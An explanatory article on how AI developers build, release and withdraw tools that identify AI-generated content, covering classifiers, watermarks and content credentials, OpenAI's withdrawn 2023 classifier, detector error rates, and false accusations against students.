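# Why AI developers release, withhold or withdraw tools that identify AI-generated content

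## What tools identify AI-generated content, and what can a developer do with them?

AI content identification is the use of software to determine whether an AI system made or altered text, images, video or audio. There are three kinds of tool. A classifier estimates from the content alone whether AI was involved. A watermark is a pattern that an AI system adds to its output during generation and that software can detect but people can't notice. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, kept in the file's metadata (descriptive data stored with the content). Watermarks and credentials carry provenance, which is information about where content came from and how it was made or edited. A detector is any program that reports whether content appears to be AI-made, whether it estimates this from the content or reads a mark.

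Anyone with enough sample text can train a classifier, but a watermark has to be added while the model is generating text, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use one. For the most widely used systems, that means a few companies, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Since 2019, these developers have released some identification tools and limited others to approved testers. OpenAI also developed a text watermark that it did not release, and withdrew a classifier less than six months after putting it online.

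### Classifiers

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free classifier for identifying AI-written text, which it later took down. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), its researchers started with texts that they believed people had written, divided each into a prompt and a response, and had language models from OpenAI and other organizations answer the same prompts. This gave them pairs of human and machine text on the same topic, which they used to train a language model to tell the two apart. Matching the topics helped because, if the human texts had been about cooking and the machine texts about law, the classifier could have learned to distinguish the topics rather than human and machine writing.

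A classifier needs examples of human and machine writing but no cooperation from the developer whose model's output it checks, so independent companies such as Pangram can sell one. Classifiers rely largely on habits of style, such as AI models' overuse of the word "quietly", which Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions. A positive result means that the text resembles the machine-written examples more than the human ones, and some people write that way. A negative result means only that the text lacks this resemblance, which may also be true of machine text that someone has edited, or of text unlike anything in the training set. A classifier cannot identify the source of content that would be the same whoever wrote it, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, an example OpenAI gives.

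Because many models share these habits, a classifier guesses whether content was made by AI in general rather than by a particular model. Even a classifier built for one model can flag content from others. OpenAI built one to recognize images from its DALL·E 3 generator, and it also flagged about 5 to 10% of images from other AI models, according to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024).

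### Watermarks

Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 watermark the text they write. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would work equally well. After "the weather was cold and", for example, either "grey" or "overcast" would do, and the model ordinarily uses a random number to choose between them. In watermarked text, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few words that came before. It still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can work out which choices it would have produced and measure how closely the text matches them.

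Adding a watermark requires access to the model during generation, and detecting it requires the key. A positive result means that Claude probably chose many of the words, but it doesn't show whose ideas they express. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the whole translation will carry the mark because Claude chose every English word. An essay in which Claude only corrected the commas may have no detectable mark.

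A mark may be missing for many reasons. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several, including that the passage is too short to test, that it was heavily edited or paraphrased, and that the model wrote it before Anthropic had added marking to that model. Sums and much computer code hold little of the pattern because they leave the model little freedom of wording. The text may also come from another company's AI.

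Pictures and sound can carry watermarks too. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) describes SynthID, Google DeepMind's image watermark, which uses two neural networks trained together. One slightly changes the pixels, and the other learns to find those changes, even after someone filters the image or compresses the file. Google DeepMind later extended SynthID to text from Google's Gemini app, and Claude's watermark is a version of that text method.

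When the first SynthID image tool detected no watermark, Google told users that the picture was unlikely to have come from Imagen, the company's image generator. OpenAI has put SynthID into its own images since May 2026. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) takes the more defensible position that a missing mark supports no conclusion, because marks do not always survive.

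### Content credentials

The images that OpenAI's tools generate also carry a content credential, which follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of software companies, news organizations, camera makers and others. According to C2PA's explainer, the program that makes the file first records statements about it, such as which tool made it, when, and whether AI was involved. The program then computes a hash of the file's contents, a short string that would come out different if the contents changed. Finally, it signs the statements and the hash with a private key that only the signer holds.

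To check a credential, a program recomputes the hash from the file, compares it with the signed one, and tests the signature with the signer's public key, which anyone may have. A certificate ties that key to a named company through a chain of certifying authorities. C2PA (2025) notes that secure connections to websites rely on the same chain. The program also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. If a user later edits the picture with software that supports the standard, the software adds the change to the record. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user generates a picture of a caterpillar and then gives it a Santa hat, and the second picture's credential shows that it was edited.

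A valid credential is good evidence that a particular signer made particular statements about a file, but C2PA itself makes clear that it is not evidence that the picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds that even the guarantee against alteration is narrower than people suppose, because the specification leaves an "exclusion range" of the file unchecked. OpenAI argued in 2024 that signed metadata, unlike a watermark, produces no false positives. This is true in the sense that nobody gets a valid OpenAI signature by accident, but signed metadata can still produce a false positive on the question most people are asking, which is whether an AI made the picture. Claude attaches its credential even to files it has only processed, so a genuine photograph that someone used Claude to convert can carry an AI company's signature.

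*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip out its credential. C2PA's own answer to whether people should distrust media without a credential is "Maybe." *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that before readers could distrust every picture without one, genuine pictures would need credentials too, and the sites that host them would have to preserve the data. In October 2023, the Leica M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its photographs, but attaching a credential remains optional.

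The standard offers a partial fix for pictures that lose their metadata. An invisible watermark in the picture can point to a copy of the credential in online storage, so that a program can still recover it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that signed metadata works for text only inside structures such as Office documents and PDF files. A paragraph pasted from a chat window has nowhere to keep a credential, so a watermark is the only mark it can carry.

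Both kinds of mark identify the output of particular developers. A watermark detector tests for a particular key, so Anthropic's key finds only Claude's text, even though Google uses a related method. Companies can pool their marks. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google's SynthID Detector reads marks in media from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao. Credentials are more open, since any program that supports the standard can read any signer's record. But neither watermarks nor credentials can reveal anything about output that its maker never marked. A teacher usually wants to know whether any AI wrote an essay, and only a classifier is designed to detect that.

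### Counting a detector's mistakes

Three quantities describe how a detector performs in use. In a hypothetical example, a school checks 100 essays, 20 written by AI and 80 by students.

| | Detector flags the essay | Detector passes the essay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| A student wrote it | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of items not made by AI that it wrongly flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are AI-made, here 20%. The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are mistaken, which also depends on the base rate.

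A developer can usually raise the detection rate by making the detector flag text more readily, but this also produces more false positives, so either figure means little when quoted alone. On a deliberately hard set of English texts, OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 26% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. The company's later text watermark does better. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that it was detected in about 80% of 200-token passages (some 150 words) on psychology, with the false positive rate set at a target of 1%. The developer can't control the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-written, because it differs from one classroom or newsroom to the next.

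### Decisions that people run together

When a company "releases a detector" or "refuses to watermark", several separate choices lie behind the phrase.

A developer can build a tool without releasing it. OpenAI hired a researcher to work on text watermarking in 2022, according to a case study from Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit, and in 2023 it commissioned a poll of 18,000 people in nine countries on the disclosure and detection of AI content. By August 2024 it had a working text watermark, which it said was still under consideration. It did not announce one for ChatGPT until October 2026, when EU law called for it.

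Marking means putting a watermark or credential into the output. A developer must decide in which countries to do this and whether users can choose. Anthropic and OpenAI made different decisions under the same EU law. Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide, saying that it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Users cannot turn the mark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. OpenAI chose to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex within the EU. For business customers who use its models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, the watermark is off by default, but they can turn it on in any country.

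Offering a detector is a separate decision from marking content, because some marks can only be checked with a secret key. Credentials use a public key, so anyone with suitable software can check a signed file. A text watermark of the kind Anthropic uses relies on a secret key, so a developer can mark every sentence its model writes without giving readers any way to test for the mark. Most readers of Claude's text can't test for it. Anthropic offers a free checker for credentials on files, but its watermark detector for text is in private preview, open to bodies such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational organizations, and to some business customers. OpenAI likewise lets the public check images and audio but takes applications for its text detector.

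The effect of withdrawing a tool also depends on its type. Taking down a web classifier ends its use at once. OpenAI could not have done this with its 2019 detector for the language model GPT-2, because it had released the detector itself for research. It knew that the release would also help people evade the detector. If a developer shuts down a watermark detector, the watermarks remain in everything its model has already generated, and anyone who still has the key can detect them.

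These are the main decisions up to December 2026.

| Date | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes a detector for GPT-2 text; it catches about 95%, which OpenAI considers too low for use on its own | OpenAI |
| 31 January 2023 | OpenAI releases a free text classifier | OpenAI |
| 20 July 2023 | OpenAI withdraws it, citing low accuracy | OpenAI |
| 29 August 2023 | Google offers SynthID image watermarks to a limited number of cloud customers | Gowal and Kohli |
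| Early 2024 | OpenAI adds content credentials to DALL·E 3 images | OpenAI |
| By mid-2024 | Google watermarks text from the Gemini app | Google DeepMind |
| 7 May 2024 | OpenAI opens its image classifier to applications from selected testers | OpenAI |
| 4 August 2024 | OpenAI discloses that it has a text watermark and has not released it | OpenAI |
| 19 May 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to images and previews a public verification tool | OpenAI |
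| July 2026 | Anthropic signs the EU Code of Practice on marking AI content | Anthropic |
| 31 July 2026 | OpenAI extends watermarking and public verification to audio | OpenAI |
| From 2 August 2026 | Anthropic marks text and files from newly launched Claude models worldwide | Anthropic |
| 5 October 2026 | OpenAI announces text watermarks for the EU, with a detector for approved applicants | Rijo |
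| 7 October 2026 | Google opens its SynthID Detector for images, video and audio to everyone, after more than a year with selected testers | Simons |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic has extended text watermarks to older models; its text detector is still in private preview | Anthropic |

### Whose interests differ

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated output identifiable by machines. The Code of Practice that Anthropic signed is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers have to supply the technology and answer for its mistakes, and some have publicly expressed reservations about it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which announces the company's own text watermark, describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

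A developer's users may have honest reasons to dislike a mark. OpenAI worried in 2024 that a text watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language. Social media platforms decide whether a credential survives an upload, and Young and colleagues ask them to preserve and display it, though this work largely benefits others. Vendors such as Pangram sell estimates of whether any company's model produced a piece of content, without access to the developers' watermark keys. A free detector from a developer would do part of the same job.

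People who check content, such as teachers and fact-checkers, want one tool that covers all models and gives a firm answer on a short passage. The people they accuse need a way to contest the result. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* compares AI classifiers with plagiarism software, which can show the passage a student copied. A classifier has no such passage to show, so a student it wrongly flags has no source to examine and dispute.

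## Why did OpenAI withdraw its text classifier in 2023?

OpenAI released its classifier two months after ChatGPT, when New York City, Los Angeles and other large US school districts had begun to block the chatbot. Some educators were waiting for a detector. A technology specialist at a Maryland district expected schools to lift their blocks eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was running (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*).

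Users pasted at least 1,000 characters into a web page, and the classifier gave the text one of five labels, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. OpenAI reported that 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written texts in its hard test set got the top label. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only about 20% of the human texts and 12% of the AI texts got one of the bottom two labels. By subtraction, about 71% of the human texts and 62% of the AI texts were labeled "unclear" or "possibly" AI-generated, so the classifier gave no usable answer for most texts of either kind.

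OpenAI warned that its classifier was very unreliable on short texts, much worse in languages other than English, and sometimes confidently wrong about human writing. Light editing could get AI text past it. OpenAI also said at launch that it had "not thoroughly assessed" text that people and AI wrote together (Goodwin, *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available*). Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker, "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to."

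OpenAI said it released such a weak tool "to get feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one are useful". It took the classifier down on 20 July 2023, citing a "low rate of accuracy".

### The GPT-2 detector of 2019

OpenAI had been just as cautious about an earlier detector that scored far better in tests. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company built it. OpenAI began with a simple program that looked only at how often a text used particular words and word pairs. It distinguished human text from the smallest GPT-2 model's text with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 74% for the largest model, where guessing would have scored 50%. The company then trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text rather than writing it, on GPT-2's output. That detector was about 95% accurate on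 a test with 5,000 passages from the web and 5,000 from GPT-2.

The 95% is the detector's accuracy, the share of all passages it sorted correctly, although OpenAI called it a detection rate in its announcement. OpenAI still advised combining the detector with metadata, human judgment and public education.

The 95% and 26% detection rates come from different tests, so the fall between them doesn't show that OpenAI became worse at detection. The 2019 test used long passages from a model family that the detector had trained on. The 2023 classifier was tested on text from many models, in a set that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult, and the company said it was significantly more reliable than the old detector on text from recent systems. Solaiman and colleagues had already found that the 2019 success was narrow, since a detector trained on text generated with one setting for choosing words could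 do no better than chance on text from the same model with another setting.

OpenAI did not withdraw the GPT-2 detector, and Microsoft still offers it in a model catalogue as *roberta-base-openai-detector*. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested it on human writing and on text from GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini models. Even at its best threshold, it wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

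### What a flag was worth

Suppose a college runs 1,000 essays through the 2023 classifier, and AI wrote 100 of them. The classifier flags 26 of those 100. It also flags 9% of the 900 that students wrote, which is 81. Only 26 of the 107 flags (24%) are correct, so a teacher who treats every flag as proof will accuse about three honest students for each one who used AI.

If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The table applies this formula to the 2023 classifier and to a much better hypothetical detector.

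| Detector | Base rate | Right flags per 1,000 essays | Wrong flags per 1,000 essays | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier (26% detection, 9% false positives) | 10% | 26 | 81 | 24% |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 50% | 130 | 45 | 74% |
| Hypothetical detector (80% detection, 1% false positives) | 10% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| Hypothetical detector | 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |

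The flags from OpenAI's 2023 classifier are right three times as often when AI wrote half the essays as when it wrote a smaller share. According to *OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector*, GPTZero, a commercial rival, said in July 2023 that it recognized 85% of AI-written articles and 99% of human ones. At those rates, more than half of a detector's flags would be wrong in a class where almost nobody uses AI. Brookings, a US research institute, considers even a 1% false positive rate unlikely to be good enough for uses such as education.

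A pass from OpenAI's classifier was even less informative than a flag. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the classifier would pass 893 essays, including 74 of the AI-written ones. Passing would therefore lower the chance that an essay was AI-written only from 10% to 8%. A college that never flagged anything would classify 900 of the 1,000 essays correctly, compared with 845 for the classifier.

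These results may understate the classifier's accuracy on ordinary essays, because the test set was deliberately hard. But OpenAI's announcement contains no figures for ordinary essays, so teachers had no better estimate to rely on.

### What changed between January and July

OpenAI said it withdrew the classifier because of its low accuracy, but that doesn't explain the timing. When OpenAI released the tool, it reported that the classifier correctly identified only 26% of AI-written text and mislabeled 9% of human-written text as AI-written. The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* also pointed out at the time of the withdrawal that the unreliability "was known all along".

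OpenAI released the classifier to get feedback, and it received some in the six months the tool was available. In its withdrawal note, OpenAI said it was "working to incorporate feedback", but it did not describe what users had said or give new error rates. If the release was a trial of whether a weak detector is useful, the withdrawal suggests that it is not, though OpenAI has not said so.

OpenAI also wrote in the note that it was researching "more effective provenance techniques for text" and had committed to building ways for people to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. The Decoder took this commitment to be part of a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the White House. This shift explains where OpenAI's effort went, but it is a weaker explanation for closing a free web page that the company could have left running during its other work.

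*OpenAI Quietly Removes AI Writing Detector* suggests that the classifier was "not improving fast enough", but this was the reporter's guess. The classifier may even have been getting worse, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after testing the classifier, and its own GPT-2 research had found text from larger models harder to detect. No published test shows whether the classifier did get worse.

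The best evidence that OpenAI worried about how people used the results is the advice for teachers it published some weeks later, around the start of September 2023. Its answer to the question "Do AI detectors work?" began "In short, no", as Ars Technica's *OpenAI admits that AI writing detectors don't work* (2023) reported. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, which has a later version of the answer, explains that detectors were not reliable enough when teachers might be making judgments about students "with potentially lasting consequences". It adds that a detector OpenAI had tried to train labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. There were also signs that such tools could disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language, or whose writing was formulaic or concise.

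OpenAI offered this as its view of detectors in general and did not say that this was why it withdrew the classifier. Still, this view explains the timing better than poor accuracy alone. The error rates were the same in July as in January, but by July schools had spent a semester deciding what to do about suspected AI essays. The classifier was an obvious tool for teachers to rely on, even though OpenAI had described it as a complement to other methods. Most likely, OpenAI first treated the 9% false positive rate as a limitation to disclose and later came to see it as a risk to students, but it has published nothing that confirms this or rules it out.

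### How OpenAI handled the withdrawal

OpenAI's public notice was two sentences at the top of a nearly six-month-old blog post. Goodwin found that the classifier's own web address led to a "Page Not Found" message, so teachers who returned to the tool found no explanation there. Times Higher Education reported the withdrawal on 26 July, six days after the date in the notice.

OpenAI left the original post online, including the error rates and the list of limits. Its note about the closure gave an unflattering reason but no advice for anyone who had already acted on a result. This was a serious omission, because by OpenAI's own figures most flags would have been wrong wherever few students used AI. The company could easily have added a sentence telling teachers not to rely on past flags and to reopen any case that rested on one.

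The note also did not mention other companies' detectors, which universities were taking up quickly. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many of them already used, had recently announced that its AI detector had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education. OpenAI partly addressed this omission in September with advice that, as Ars Technica quoted it, covered other developers' tools as well as its own. In the later version, OpenAI says it "cannot comment" on the usefulness of others' tools, but still asserts in passing that detectors cannot accurately identify AI-generated content.

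### Are text classifiers still that inaccurate?

That assertion is now out of date for unaltered AI text. The best commercial classifiers rarely flag human writing, and several independent tests have found that they catch most unaltered AI text. The table gives results for two leading products, Pangram and GPTZero.

| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas (reviews, blogs, news, novels, résumés) | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0.7% of 1,992 | Pangram 1.3–2.7%, GPTZero 0.3–2.9%, depending on the AI model |
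| *Synthetic Sources* (2026) (mixed web and academic text) | None of 200 by either | None by either |
| Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (abstracts that AI wrote from the full article) | None of 306 by either | Pangram about 3%, GPTZero about 15% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (rewritten abstracts) | Pangram 1 of 5,000 | Pangram 6.5–79.8%, depending on the AI model |

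The low false positive rates call for some caution. A detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human-written texts could still wrongly flag about 1.5% of human writing. Researchers mostly test on old public text because they can be sure people wrote it, but a vendor could have included that text in its training data. Student writing is harder to obtain. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for both products when counting only essays labeled entirely "AI". But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results. Because applicants each submit several essays, an honest applicant has several chances of being falsely flagged.

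Nakajima and Mizuno report a much wider range of miss rates than the other tests did. They had 23 language models reduce abstracts from a scientific journal to key points, then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's versions and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. To see why a new model's text can be so hard to detect, they trained their own detectors, setting each to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's own output typically caught 99.9% of it. One trained only on the same company's earlier models usually caught more than 85%, but the rate fell to 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models also differed most from that of their predecessors.

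Retraining on text from all 23 models did not solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 separate detectors and counted an abstract as AI-generated if any of them flagged it. This caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged under 1% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of those generated by Muse-Glimmer.

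OpenAI's warning about editing has held up better than its claim about accuracy. People who want to hide AI use can run the text through a "humanizer", which rewrites it to get past detectors. In 2025, when Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT, Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten texts in any genre, while GPTZero often missed half or more. But a year later, when Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, both detectors missed more than 96%.

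Text written partly by AI is also hard to classify. Karr and colleagues had a Gemini model improve the prose of human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Whether these flags are errors depends on a school's rules, because the AI changed the wording but did not supply the research. The two products also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 news articles that Pangram had labeled clearly human or clearly AI. GPTZero labeled 118 differently, including 108 that Pangram had labeled AI.

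So the 2023 verdict on classifiers has partly reversed. Wrong flags were the main danger with OpenAI's tool, but a flag from Pangram is usually strong evidence that AI produced much of the wording. A pass may mean very little. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 texts and Pangram performed as it did on Muse-Glimmer, where its result was worst, it would flag about 20 of the AI texts and miss the other 80. It would also flag at most one human text, even at the top of the range that Nakajima and Mizuno consider plausible for its false positive rate, so about 95% of its flags would be right.

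Such figures also go out of date quickly. Nakajima and Mizuno recommend retesting a detector with every new model release, on both the new model and older ones. On 30 September 2026, after they had finished their queries, Pangram retired the version they had tested.

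## What harm do false accusations do?

Detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on two sets of essays that people must have written, because both sets were older than ChatGPT. The sets were 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by US eighth graders. The detectors included GPTZero and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, but not the classifier that OpenAI withdrew in July 2023. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

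Liang and colleagues traced the difference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word of a text. Language models usually generate likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. People writing in a second language have a smaller vocabulary and also rely on common words. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had reworded both sets, so a detector that responded to AI involvement should have flagged both more often. The researchers point out that non-native writers might therefore need AI to avoid being accused of using it.

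The study was small, and its two groups differed in age and assigned task as well as first language. Most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, which was then four years old.

### Later tests of the bias

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a current commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. Plagramme did much better than the 2023 tools but still flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays, while flagging none of the American ones. Perplexity no longer explained the gap, since it had almost no correlation with Plagramme's scores. In Czech, the study found no consistent bias in any of the three detectors it tested. Learners of Czech make many grammatical errors, which raise perplexity and seem to outweigh the effect of a small vocabulary.

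*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, the largest test on real applicants, found no bias in GPTZero's results on 7,462 applications to an American master's program. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and it made no more mistakes on international applicants, or on those who had submitted English test scores, than on others.

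| Test | Detector | Non-native writers wrongly flagged | Native writers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Seven detectors from 2023 (average) | 61% of 91 English essays | 5% of 88 |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | 23% of the same 91 | 0% of the same 88 |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | 2% of 100 Czech essays | 1% of 100 |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* | GPTZero | Almost none | Almost none |

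Other recent work is less reassuring. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review in medical education, reports median false positive rates of 56% for non-native writers and 3% for native writers across six experiments. A comparison of tools in PeerJ Computer Science found that the most accurate tool overall was also the most biased, according to The Brighter Side of News (*AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds*).

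Detectors differ so much that a student can learn little from a median across several tools about the one a particular university uses. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each before and after correction by a human editor at the company Wordvice. On the unedited documents from before 2023, the false positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ran from 0% to 100%. After human editing, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the documents (32% instead of 25%) and MAGE flagged fewer (8% instead of 17%). The researchers applied one cutoff to all 13 tools, so tuning might improve the worst of them. They tested no commercial products, and without a group of native writers they could not measure bias directly.

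The type of writing matters too. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 93% of the pre-2023 documents in that test, but the same kind of detector flagged only 1.7% of about 60,000 Reddit posts in Chambers and Kelley (2026), *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. The researchers were checking a common complaint among autistic writers, that people and software mistake their style for a machine's. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is real but small, the detector is obsolete, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from where people posted.

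Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this about twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. The survey relies on the teenagers' own accounts and can't distinguish bias in detectors from bias in teachers.

### From accusation to outcome

Orion Newby submitted a history paper in November 2024, during his first semester at Adelphi University in New York. He has language and auditory processing disorders, and he had worked on the paper with a tutor from the university's support program for students with disabilities. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, and the professor, who also thought it didn't sound like Newby, gave it a zero. According to Newsday, Newby submitted the paper to two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written. The university's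 academic integrity officer ruled against him anyway, then rejected his appeal.

Newby sued under New York's Article 78 procedure, according to Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education*. In January 2026 the judge found the university's decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to clear his record. His family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs.

The judge criticized the process more than the software. The officer had ignored the two contrary results, and the same person had decided both the case and the appeal. A student cannot clear himself just by finding a detector that passes his essay. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the detectors disagreed about 71 of the 91 TOEFL essays, so either side could usually have found one that supported it.

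Australian Catholic University handled accusations on a much larger scale. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that internal documents seen by the broadcaster ABC recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. That share does not show how many students were innocent, because some dismissed cases may have involved cheating that nobody could prove, and some students found guilty may have been honest.

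Madeleine, a nursing student in her final year, was one of those cleared. The investigation took six months, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs. She didn't get one, and she believes the transcript was part of the reason. A paramedic student whose essay Turnitin had marked as 84% AI-written gave the university dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked for the evidence against him, he received a copy of his own essay with the highlighting removed. Staff also asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

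The university says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that it regularly relied on the score alone. Both could be true if the university dismissed these cases only at the end of an investigation, but by then the false accusation had already harmed students like Madeleine.

Some staff begin investigations without trusting the detection tool. UMSU, the student union at the University of Melbourne, describes a student who prepared for an interrogation, but the hearing lasted about five minutes. The only question was whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The person running the hearing then acknowledged how unreliable the technology was, and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

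Cases like these become public because someone complained, so they can't show how often accusations are false. The same is true of the four AI cases that the student complaints body for England and Wales published in July 2025. Three involved international or second-language students, and the body upheld three of the four complaints at least in part, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026). There is less research on how an accusation affects a student. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes one of the few studies, which asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever been investigated for misconduct of any kind, not just AI use.

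A flag does less damage when a teacher talks to the student before deciding whether they cheated. The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) describes how an instructor named Hahn called in a student after a Turnitin flag and asked to see notes. The student immediately produced drafts and highlighted readings, and Hahn concluded that Turnitin was wrong. He had noticed over the semester that Turnitin flagged international students much more often.

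Outside universities, an accused writer may get no hearing. A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a year-old post after Pangram labeled one passage 100% AI-written with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer denies using AI, but he got the same result when he ran the passage himself, and he knew his word would not convince other people. Even a very accurate detector will produce some cases like this. Nakajima and Mizuno measured Pangram's rate of wrong flags at one in 5,000. Turnitin checked 65 million essays in its first three months. If humans had written all of them, a detector with that error rate would have wrongly flagged 13,000.

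### Why universities drop detectors or keep them

Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025, after finding it ineffective. Internal documents show that the university had known of problems for more than a year. Its concerns included the tool's reliability, the AI text it missed, and students' inability to see how it had reached its result, according to *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, a blog post by the consultancy CAQA. A lower error rate wouldn't fix the last problem, because students can't rebut a percentage score without knowing what it is based on.

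Some universities are changing assignments instead. The University of Sydney allows AI in some assessments and holds others under secure conditions. Newsday reports that some professors now require students to complete assignments in class with pencil and paper.

The universities that keep the detector mostly describe it as one piece of evidence among several. Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that the professor had also relied on ten years of grading experience. Turnitin warns that its score should not be the only basis for action against a student. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the other evidence is a teacher's impression that the essay reads like AI, since that impression and the score may depend on the same features of the prose. A draft or a conversation with the student about the essay provides evidence that is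 independent of the score.

### What detection companies advertise

A chatbot company has a commercial reason to fear a detector that works, while the income of a company that sells detectors depends on customers believing its product works, whether or not it does.

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, advertised its detector as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, announced a settlement with the company in April 2025.

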